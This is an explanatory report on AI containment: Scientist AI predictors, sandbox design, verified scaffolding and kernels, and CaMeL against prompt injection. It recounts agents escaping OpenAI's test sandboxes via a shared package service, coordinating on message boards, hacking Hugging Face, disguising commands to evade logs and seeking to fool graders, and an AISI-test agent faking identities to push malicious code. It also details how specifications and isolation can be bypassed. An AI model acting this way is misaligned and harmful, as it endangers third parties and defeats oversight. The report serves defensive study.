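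The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If each of these 10,000 mistakes had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making them all would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or one in 10 to the power of 20,000. The paper presents this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence, but the number is so small because the example does. A network that had learned one wrong rule about vulnerable people could make all 10,000 mistakes because of that rule. If the rule had a 1% chance of arising, the chance of making all the mistakes would also be 1%.

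The proof is short once you accept its assumptions, but showing that C and R are small is difficult. Nobody can compute either directly. A search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but could not prove it by finding none. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on the Predictor. The paper also measures danger by the best estimate available from the training data, so its proof gives no protection against hazards that the data do not reveal.

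### What LawZero has built

LawZero's main results so far are theoretical. The 2026 paper states what relabelling the training data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves experimental tests to future work. LawZero does not appear to have published any test of the Predictor or the guardrail.

LawZero has published measurements on existing language models. In one experiment described on its *Research* page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence. They then asked the models which sentence it was, and the models often answered with perfect accuracy. The result is relevant to whether a model can tell that someone is testing or training it, but it does not show whether Scientist AI works.

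Patriquin (2026) reported in July, in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not settled on a final product. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources that month for training and evaluating core components. Be Giant reported in November that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

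The 2025 plan was to make the first guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model. If LawZero does that, its first product will start from a model trained to imitate people, which the full design is meant to avoid. Testing it would show whether the guardrail is useful but would provide little evidence about the theorem.

### From predictor to agent

The software loop that turns a chatbot into an agent would also turn a predictor into one, if each question were about which action was most likely to achieve a goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could build such a loop deliberately or by accident. In an online debate about their 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic argues that they draw too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but if someone treats its outputs as moves, it becomes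 a chess player without any change to the model.

One reply in the same debate is that training on outcomes makes a system dangerous because it selects outputs that bring those outcomes about, even when people try to prevent them. Training a predictor instead selects outputs that are true, regardless of what people do with them. On this view, a feedback loop could still produce dangerous agency, but asking for a single plan is much less worrying.

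This argument is a good defence of a predictor that people consult, but not of one that runs in a loop. LawZero proposes putting any agency in separate code that people can audit, and having a guardrail check each action. That protects only systems whose operators keep the guardrail, and someone who stole the weights could write a loop without it.

### Whether anyone would choose a system that does not act

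Agents are more valuable to many customers because they can finish work unattended. Bengio and colleagues recognised in 2025 that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems. They argued that a predictor could still provide many of the benefits, particularly in science. It could propose experiments based on how much each should reduce uncertainty between competing theories, and people could carry them out. Such a predictor would be valuable, but it would not replace an agent that completes a software project overnight.

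Bengio now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The theorem does not establish this, because it does not cover such agents. Wiblin also reports that critics worry Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because leading systems are improving so quickly and are so expensive to match.

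A non-agentic system might need more computation than an agentic one to reach the same level of ability. A participant in the online debate points out that this extra computation could make agency more likely to emerge. Nobody knows how large this effect would be.

The guardrail has better commercial prospects than the oracle because customers could keep using their agents. Patriquin reports that major insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI, which gives companies a financial reason to want a guardrail. Recent incidents may add to the demand. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

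### Answers that change what they predict

An oracle can affect the world without any tools, because people act on its answers. If training rewarded it for long-term accuracy, it might score better by giving answers that make the world more predictable. Even without such a reward, some questions have more than one correct answer. For example, depositors might leave their money in a bank if a published forecast gives it a 5% chance of failing, but rush to withdraw it if the forecast is 90%, so either forecast could be accurate once published.

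One solution in the 2025 paper is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This removes the feedback, but the imagined situation has to be consistent with what the system has learned. Calculating a conditional probability requires dividing by the probability of the condition, so if the condition is impossible, the result is undefined and any answer fits.

In the 2026 version, the Predictor estimates the effects of publishing each possible forecast. If several would prove accurate once published, the surrounding software uses an explicit rule to choose among them, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. People can inspect that rule, so this is better than leaving the choice to a neural network. But whoever writes the rule gains some influence over whether the bank survives.

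Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a second copy of Scientist AI to check whether an answer would cause harm. The copy would probably share the first one's blind spots, so a single flaw could defeat both at once, which is called a common-cause failure. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with different, partly independent controls, which should reduce that risk.

### Signs that a predictor is pursuing goals

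According to the 2026 paper, a system shows a statistical sign of goal-seeking when it reliably produces an outcome that would almost never happen unless the system were aiming for it. In a guardrail, a warning sign would be a pattern of errors that all help the same plan. Occasional underestimates of harm are ordinary mistakes, but they are much more suspicious if they recur in just the cases where the error would let an agent copy itself or avoid shutdown.

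Bengio and colleagues also give an example based on symmetry, in which a number moves up or down by one at each step and a published forecast influences the direction. If up and down are otherwise equivalent, a disinterested Predictor's bias at +5 should be the mirror image of its bias at −5. A Predictor steering the number towards +10 would push it up from both places, which breaks the symmetry. A Predictor steering it towards zero would go undetected, because that goal is symmetrical. Real situations rarely offer such clear symmetry, and Bengio and colleagues say that consequence-invariance is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour alone.

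The design allows some simpler checks. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so the same question should always get the same answer. Its estimate of last year's rainfall should not change if the question mentions that a low figure would lead to the Predictor being replaced. The Explainer's steps should also support the final probability. If they do not, something else in the network may be driving the answer.

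Passing these checks would not rule out a hidden goal. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that a system trained this way might withhold knowledge but would not lie. The later paper concedes that parts of the network might hold beliefs that the network cannot express in words and no explanation would reveal.

Operators should also check the software around the model, where changes are much easier to see. They should look for any added memory store, tool connection or program that feeds each answer into the next question.

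## Isolating an AI system while it runs

Developers will keep building AI agents because many customers want systems that finish work for them. They can still limit what an agent affects by having its actions carried out in a sandbox. The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox on separate servers, and the scaffolding sends its commands in and brings back the results.

According to *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, AISI's controlling software sits outside the sandbox and starts everything that happens inside. The software has to read whatever comes back, so even a well-sealed sandbox has one way out. AISI expects that agents may one day try to attack this software and is considering defences.

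### The confinement problem

Computer scientists studied isolation long before AI agents existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program without letting it pass the customer's data to the program's owner. The program could write the data to a file that the owner can read. Less obviously, it could encode the data in the bill it produces, or vary how heavily it uses the computer so that another program can detect the pattern. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information.

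Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson considered this impractical. He proposed instead that it call only programs that are trusted or also confined. The trusted programs must then block every channel that could leak information, which requires a complete list of those channels. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and he noted that a leak generally leaves no sign.

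Lampson was concerned only with information getting out. An agent can also change things outside and search for channels its operators never thought of.

### Setting up a sandbox

Good practice still starts with Lampson's list:

1. List every channel in and out. AISI sorts restrictions into three groups: the tools a model may use, the host computer where its commands run, and the network. The list should include shared services, stored passwords and anything that tells the agent where it is. In one experiment, AISI blocked an agent's outside network access, apart from its link to language models, and asked it to explore. The agent identified AISI by name and worked out the operator's full name, with help from domain names left in the network settings.
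2. Deny everything by default. A channel that nobody listed then has a better chance of being closed.
3. Open only what the task needs. An agent that needs three software packages can have copies of those three, without a connection to a service that fetches anything. NVIDIA advises operators to require approval every time an agent wants to do something that breaks isolation, since approving once and allowing it from then on is not an adequate control.
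4. Separate runs from each other. Each run should have its own environment and its own login details, and operators should clear out leftover code and passwords before the next one.
5. Log outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit the record of its actions can hide them.
6. Decide beforehand which alarm stops the run, who can stop it, and what happens if nobody answers.

Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to give false alarms. They also distinguished semantic tripwires, which react to the content of a system's plans, from technical ones, which react to events such as code running where it should not. Technical tripwires are easier to define in advance because nobody has to interpret the system's plans.

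The third step usually requires the biggest sacrifice, since an agent with fewer connections can do less. Babcock and colleagues sorted containment by how much inconvenience researchers would accept. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and virtual machines. Medium containment adds modest inconveniences, such as independent supervision in real time, which the operators test with drills. Heavy containment is meant to hold a superintelligence. For example, researchers might let the system answer only a few yes-or-no questions and shuffle the answers before anyone sees them. Babcock and colleagues expected that a developer in a competitive race would not adopt heavy containment, because doing so would make the developer fall behind.

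Since every product they examined had serious flaws, they recommended stacking several different kinds of barrier and monitoring each one for attempts to break it. An agent would then have to exploit several unrelated flaws to escape, and a failed attempt on one barrier would alert the operators before the agent reached the next.

### Containers, virtual machines and disconnected computers

Operators mostly choose among three kinds of barrier. A container gives a program its own files and settings, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host computer. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to get through the software underneath. Stripped-down virtual machines, called micro VMs, start quickly enough for an operator to use a new one for every run. An air-gapped computer has no network connection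 to the outside.

| Barrier | Strength | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Weakest: one kernel flaw or careless setting can be enough | Very low | The shared kernel, and any service it can reach |
| Micro VM | Stronger: an agent must also defeat the virtualisation layer | Low to moderate; specialised chips are harder to connect | Flaws in that layer, and any service it can reach |
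| Air-gapped computer | Strongest against escape over a network | High: people must carry software in and results out | Those people, and tampering inside the gap |

Containers are adequate for routine tests of weaker models. But AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that leading models can reliably break out of containers that have common configuration mistakes, so the test it describes runs each container inside a hardened virtual machine.

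Air gaps are common in some other industries. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, which often have no internet connection. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that she considers the nuclear industry's idea of safety very different from that of big technology companies.

An air gap is harder to arrange for a leading AI model than for a reactor's control system because the model normally runs on separate servers, which must also be isolated from outside networks. An air gap also does not prevent the tampering with tests and monitoring that worries Babcock and colleagues, so the operator still needs protected logs.

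### The person who reads the output

Even an air-gapped system must give its answers to someone, and it might persuade that person to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, tested this with a role-playing game. One person plays an AI, another plays a gatekeeper, and they exchange text for at least two hours. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly agrees to release it, and the rules forbid real bribes and threats.

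Yudkowsky played the AI in two AI-box experiments, in March and July 2002, and promised the gatekeepers $10 and $20 respectively if they kept him in. Both let him out. In *Re*, a mailing list reply, Yudkowsky (2002) refused to publish the conversations because readers would decide that they would have resisted the arguments. He later lost some games, according to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*.

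Two secret games with volunteers show that a person can persuade some gatekeepers, but they give little evidence of how often this would work. The games' rules also leave out accidental release, a danger that Babcock and colleagues describe. For example, plugging in a device may look harmless to someone who does not know what it connects. However, few people need to deal with a contained system directly, so a developer can select and train them carefully.

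### What the impossibility proof leaves open

Some sceptics think that no sandbox can hold a sufficiently capable system. They can cite a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, based on the halting problem, that no procedure can always tell whether a program will do harm. To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and that its input includes the state of the world.

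*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, argues that engineers only have to predict what particular programs will do, just as Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. It adds that engineers could design an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no test can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but argues that developers could build models from operations already proven to be aligned and require every run to end after a finite number of steps. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI systems are uncontainable, notes that the impossibility proof covers only arbitrary programs.

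CSER's suggestion suits a system with a fixed set of functions better than it suits today's agents, which routinely write and run new programs. For agents, the better answer is that a sandbox doesn't have to predict what a program will do. A time limit, for example, stops every program, even one that would otherwise run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues also allow for approximate solutions, whose error rate could be made as small as desired but never zero. The theorem is therefore no reason to give up on sandboxes. Nor can it be used to work out how long a particular sandbox will hold, which depends on ordinary engineering.

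### How agents got out of OpenAI's tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, to learn how dangerous a model could be and what safeguards it would need before release. OpenAI had therefore switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work.

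Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access. The agents could, however, download software packages through an internal service that they all shared, and they eventually got out through that service. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left one another messages in the shared service during training runs, then used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
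| 26 and 27 June | Took administrator control of the service during a cyber test | A monitoring tool raised an alarm; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Found the break-in, rebuilt the service and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 and 9 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Did not notice |
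| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories | Did not notice |
| 19 to 21 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | Detected this on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

Staff investigated the June alarm and correctly found that agents in a cyber test were using the shared service as a message board and as a route through the network, but they did not treat this as a reason to stop. In July, with stronger evidence, they removed the shared login and blocked the vulnerable parts of the service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise how significant the message board was. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

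Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, OpenAI first found evidence that its own agents were involved, while investigating an alarm that agents had set off inside its network on 19 July.

### How many agents took part

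OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They posted over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one fully isolated from the others.

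Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They were looking for a way to fool the software that scored them, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. In its report, OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions and adds that training had rewarded some similar behaviour. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

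These counts cover one message board for less than a week. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Jackson and Ford object that the company that let the agents escape also chose the investigators and what they could see.

The investigation also shows why logs belong outside the sandbox. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. The two statements may refer to different records, but operators clearly need more than a list of the commands an agent appears to have sent. They also need records from the network and the host computer of what actually ran, and those records need protection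 too. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, agents inside OpenAI's own systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

### The isolation rules OpenAI adopted

Besides shutting down the models involved, OpenAI now requires all work in the affected research environment to run in micro VMs. It removed the shared package service and initially blocked all outbound connections from the VMs. High-risk work may no longer access the internet, either directly or through another system, though specific tasks may use a cached copy of web content.

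Two layers now control network access, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster of computers. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. During the incident, an agent took control of the virtual machine beneath its sandbox. The outer network controls still blocked it until it found a way around them through the shared service. A second layer therefore helps only if no shared service offers a way past both.

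OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions. Under a new rule, staff have 30 minutes after a serious alarm to prove it false, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face intrusion. That is plausible, but an alarm had already reached staff two weeks before the intrusion.

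Whether the rule would have changed the June decision depends on what counts as a false alarm. The on-call staff knew the activity was real and came from a test. Under a loose definition, they could have dismissed it again as normal behaviour for a cyber test. OpenAI is now writing a list of triggers that includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs. Either trigger would have covered what staff saw on 27 June. Even with these rules, there is no proof that the boundary will hold.

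### A new kind of threat or ordinary bad isolation

Security engineers have seen most of these mistakes before. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) blames a component that every agent could write to and that had its own internet connection. Many agents also used the same login, so the service could not tell them apart. The clean-up after the first break-in left behind material that another model found on 19 July and used to regain administrator access. Horatau adds that designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume the sandbox will eventually fail and put further barriers and monitoring behind it.

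Applying Lampson's 1973 rule would have exposed the main flaw, which was that the confined agents could call a service that was neither confined nor trustworthy. In Booth's article, Khlaaf likewise says that the environment was never truly sealed off because it was connected to the package service.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is much less confident that better isolation would be enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she calls focusing solely on securing the test environment a "losing battle". She says agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motivations, they will try as hard as they can to find holes. She wants common standards for developers and research into making models that are not motivated to cheat. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company tries to patch every escape but cannot anticipate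 everything a creative AI might do.

The events after 5 July support Cotra. OpenAI fixed a serious flaw, and within days the agents escaped through a different one. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, and hundreds of agents shared what they learned. But OpenAI had put the same kind of service back in the same place, so the second escape is also evidence for Horatau. Nobody has shown that these agents could have escaped from sandboxes with no shared service.

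Bad isolation is enough to explain how the agents got out, but the speed with which so many of them turned a design mistake into an intrusion at another company was new. A developer should therefore fix the ordinary mistakes first, but cannot assume that a sandbox will contain the next model because it contained last year's. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its research environments regularly to find new holes, which is a sensible response to both arguments.

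### The UK test that ran with internet access on

In the same month, a test at AISI went wrong even though no agent escaped. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

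In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer, whom nobody had screened or trained to act as a gatekeeper, refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The virtual machines worked as intended, and no agent tried to break out of them or attack AISI's systems. The problems came from the internet access that AISI had allowed so that agents could download tools, which also let them contact strangers. A short list of approved download sites would have been enough for getting tools, although it would also have made the test less realistic. Internet access also weakened the separation between runs, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents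 found and used.

AISI responded much faster than OpenAI. The agents' actions began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm. Live monitoring designed for the test might have caught the behaviour days earlier, but AISI had none. It is now building such monitoring and will require staff to justify internet access for each test.

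Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have wrongly grouped several incidents together. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so deliberately. Martin sees the lack of monitoring as the common failure: "You just don't test without monitoring." His criticism fits AISI well but OpenAI only partly, because OpenAI had an alarm in June and decided to carry on.

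Anthropic's case shows how hard it is to work out afterwards which channels were open. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth case that had gone unnoticed since January.

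## Proving that the boundary holds whatever the model does

Engineers can prove that some of the software around an agent enforces a rule whatever action the agent requests. Testing can't show that a sandbox will hold against the next model, because nobody can try everything a model might do. The proof requires no knowledge of the model, because it concerns ordinary software.

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply the idea to an agent's scaffolding, the software that carries out the model's requests. They compare it to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when active control fails.

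### Treating the model as a source of arbitrary actions

The method starts with an interface, a fixed list of the kinds of action an agent can request. The list might include reading a file, calling a tool and stopping, with blanks for details such as the file's name. The scaffolding turns whatever the model writes into one of these actions.

The proof replaces the model with a "havoc oracle", an empty procedure that may return any action on the list with any details filled in, so the proof has to work for all of them. The model's training, aims and intelligence don't affect the proof, because whether the model plans carefully or acts at random, the scaffolding receives a sequence of actions from the same list.

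Moon and Varshney describe the scaffolding as a state machine, whose state might be "three files read, seven steps left". When the machine receives an action, it produces an event and moves to its next state. The event is an effect on the outside world, or nothing if the machine rejects the action. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) defines which combinations of state, action, event and next state are acceptable.

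The proof uses two of these machines, a simple abstract one that expresses the safety rules and a detailed one that describes how the scaffolding operates. The theorem has two premises:

1. Every step of the abstract machine satisfies its policy, for every possible sequence of actions.
2. The detailed machine refines the abstract one. They start in matching states, each step of the detailed machine matches an abstract step with the same action, and whenever the abstract step satisfies its policy, the detailed step satisfies its own.

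If both are true, every step of the detailed machine satisfies its policy, whatever model supplies the actions. For any run of the detailed machine, we can build the matching abstract run one step at a time, using the same actions. The first premise guarantees that the abstract run is safe, and the second implies that the detailed run is therefore safe too.

Moon and Varshney checked both premises in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. To apply the theorem to a real agent, they must also assume that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the modelled interface. They call this assumption effect exclusivity, and Dafny does not check it. A proof about the scaffolding of OpenAI's agents that left out the shared package service could have remained valid throughout the Hugging Face break-in.

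According to Moon and Varshney, the guarantee does not weaken as models improve, because it depends only on how well the specification matches ordinary, predictable code. This is true of actions inside the interface, but a more capable agent is also better at finding a route that the engineers forgot to model, which makes the assumption of effect exclusivity less safe. They therefore recommend running the verified scaffolding inside a sandbox.

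### What they verified, and an empty rule they missed

They verified PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework for building agents, whose interface has four kinds of action. Their policy lets an agent read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a set number of steps. Dafny translated the verified code into Python, which they tested with both permitted and forbidden actions. The Python code recorded only permitted events.

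Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs. Moon and Varshney ran this process four times on two example agents, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked each path through an agent in at most 2.5 seconds. These figures are low, but the software was small, and Moon and Varshney have not yet tried a larger framework with dozens of action types.

An AI that writes both the specification and the proof can make its job easy by writing a specification that any program would satisfy. Moon and Varshney guarded against this in two ways. The model that wrote the safety property could see the interface but not the program, so it could not simply redescribe what the program already did. The result then had to pass three gates:

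1. The specification must be valid Dafny code.
2. A version of the proof with its main content stripped out must fail.
3. A version with a plausible mistake added must also fail.

One specification still passed all three gates, and Dafny accepted its proof, although it placed no restriction on which documents the example agent could read. The agent read documents from an approved list, but the specification template had a field only for tool calls, not for documents. When Moon and Varshney let the model see the program, it left the tool-call field empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list was then true because there were no recorded tool calls. When the model could not see the program, it recorded document reads as tool calls, so the rule did restrict them. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to something that can happen.

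The file rule has a different weakness, which is that it requires only that a file's path start with the name of the workspace folder. On most computers, two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so "/work/../secrets" starts with "/work" but leads to "/secrets", outside the workspace. The theorem does not exclude such a path, so the scaffolding would have to work out where a path leads before checking it.

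The choice of interface matters even more, because if the agent is allowed to run any command, the proof can guarantee little about what the agent does with those commands. Many coding agents need this ability. Containment verification works much better for agents with a few well-defined powers, such as issuing refunds or booking deliveries.

### A payment limit, proved and then broken

Suppose an agent may pay out at most $100 in total. Its only action is Pay(a), a request to pay a dollars. The scaffolding keeps a recorded total, s, which starts at 0. If s + a ≤ 100, the scaffolding sends the payment and adds a to s. Otherwise it rejects the request and leaves s unchanged.

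We can prove by induction that s never exceeds 100. At the start, s = 0. Now suppose s is at most 100 before some request. If the scaffolding accepts the request, the new total is s + a, which it has just checked is at most 100. If it rejects the request, the total is still s. The limit therefore holds after every request, however many the agent makes and whatever its reasons for wanting the money.

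But the specification never requires a to be positive. Suppose the payment service simply ignores negative amounts:

| Request | Check | Recorded total afterwards | Money actually paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay(−900) | 0 − 900 ≤ 100, so accepted | −$900 | $0 |
| Pay(1,000) | −900 + 1,000 ≤ 100, so accepted | $100 | $1,000 |

The recorded total never exceeded $100, so the theorem is still true, but $1,000 has left the account. The agent can repeat this any number of times.

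Rejecting negative amounts fixes this problem. A more general remedy is to specify the quantity that matters, which here is p, the money that has really left the account. It rises with each positive payment and never falls. If we try to prove that p ≤ 100 under the original rule, the induction fails, because a negative payment lowers s without lowering p. Once the scaffolding rejects negative amounts, p and s are always equal, and the proof works.

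The three gates would probably not have caught the original mistake, because the specification is valid code, it is not empty, and an incorrect proof of it would still fail.

The corrected version also has gaps. Two requests for $60 that arrive at the same time might both pass the check while s is still 0, and Moon and Varshney's model leaves out simultaneous events. An agent that finds a card number saved in a web browser could also pay without using the interface.

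### Verified kernels

Scaffolding runs on an operating system, so a flaw in the system's kernel could let an agent bypass even perfectly verified scaffolding. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux flaw that let a program gain extra privileges and had existed for nearly a decade when it was disclosed in April 2026.

seL4 is a much smaller kernel whose developers have proved that its code does what its specification requires. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 has 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C, of which the proof covers 7,500. The proof itself takes up 200,000 lines. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, some of it spent on new research and tools.

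seL4's proofs provide guarantees that ordinary sandboxes lack. In August 2026 the verification company Proofcraft (2026) finished proving that, on 64-bit Arm processors, seL4 stops programs from learning information without authorisation. It had already proved integrity, meaning that seL4 also stops them from making unauthorised changes. An agent confined to one part of such a system could not take over another part by exploiting a bug in the kernel's verified code.

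These proofs also rest on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. The hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of low-level assembly code must all work correctly. Devices that write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved, which is hard to ensure on servers full of AI chips, since those chips move data this way. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so some of Lampson's covert channels stay open.

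seL4 is small because it leaves out most of what people expect from an operating system. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) points out that complex parts such as memory management lie outside the kernel and therefore outside the proof. Agents usually need Linux programs, so an operator would probably run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4. An agent that took control of Linux would then still have to get past the verified kernel. But the proof would not protect anything inside the Linux machine, including whatever files and passwords the operator had put there.

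Strong isolation has also been inconvenient to use. Until June 2026, seL4's proof about information flow required operators to fix how much processor time each part of the system received for the whole run. Proofcraft has since proved a version that can switch between several schedules, such as one for starting up and another for normal work.

### Tracking untrusted data

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Payment limits and verified kernels do little to prevent this. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses the problem by splitting the work between two models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes them as a planner that decides what to do without ever seeing what the tools return, and a quarantined model that reads this untrusted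 material but makes no decisions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's email. The planner writes a short program that finds the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the report there. A hidden instruction in the email to send the company's passwords would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything.

An attacker might instead replace the address in the email, so that the agent follows the right plan with the wrong data. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and checks this before every tool call. A rule could forbid sending a confidential report to an address taken from an untrusted email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that permits email, where an injected instruction could make the agent send out sensitive data in an ordinary-looking message.

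CaMeL mainly defends against text written by outsiders. A planner with harmful aims could write a harmful program, and only the checks on tool calls could stop it. Containment verification instead assumes that any action may be hostile, but it has no built-in way to track where data came from, so the two would work well together.

CaMeL's guarantees are also weaker than seL4's. The planner writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that this language keeps features, such as types that can change while a program runs, that make it difficult to guarantee where information will flow. The design also makes agents less flexible, because a planner that never sees what the tools return cannot rethink the task when the results are surprising. This would be a drawback for people doing open-ended research.

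### Lies, broken hardware and silent failures

An agent that is allowed to email suppliers can lie to them. The scaffolding can check the recipient, the message length and the number of messages sent, but Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation because judging them requires interpreting the words. In AISI's July test, a verified rule could have kept the agent with the fake identities off the software project's website. If the rule had allowed the agent to post there, the proof would not have ensured that its messages were honest.

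Permitted messages can also carry stolen information. Moon and Varshney count the theft of model weights among the harms their method can prevent, but they describe sending the weights to a destination not on the approved list. An agent could still hide a password in the wording of an email to an approved address. Limits on the size and number of messages would slow such leaks, which would protect a huge file of weights much better than a short password.

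Every proof about software also assumes that the physical machine works correctly. *What the Proofs Assume* gives the example of a cosmic ray that changes a value in memory, after which the proof's predictions no longer apply. This is a smaller worry than a wrong specification, because hardware faults are rare and agents usually cannot cause them at will.

If a proof fails, Dafny rejects it and the engineers find out before anyone uses the software. But if the rule is wrong or the formal model omits an outside route, there is no warning, and people may trust the system more because it comes with a proof. Even a correct rule covers only what the software does. Proving that a permitted payment will not hurt anyone would also require a model of the world outside the software.

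### Cheaper proofs and the cost of saying what you want

Writing the proofs used to be a large part of the expense, and AI has made it far cheaper. In 2026, Anthropic produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the proof language Lean. The proof is 13 million lines long, according to SiliconANGLE. That is 65 times the length of the original seL4 proof.

Software followed within weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents at Google DeepMind had written 6.5 million lines of proof about the code that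 protects messages in the Signal app. This took four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

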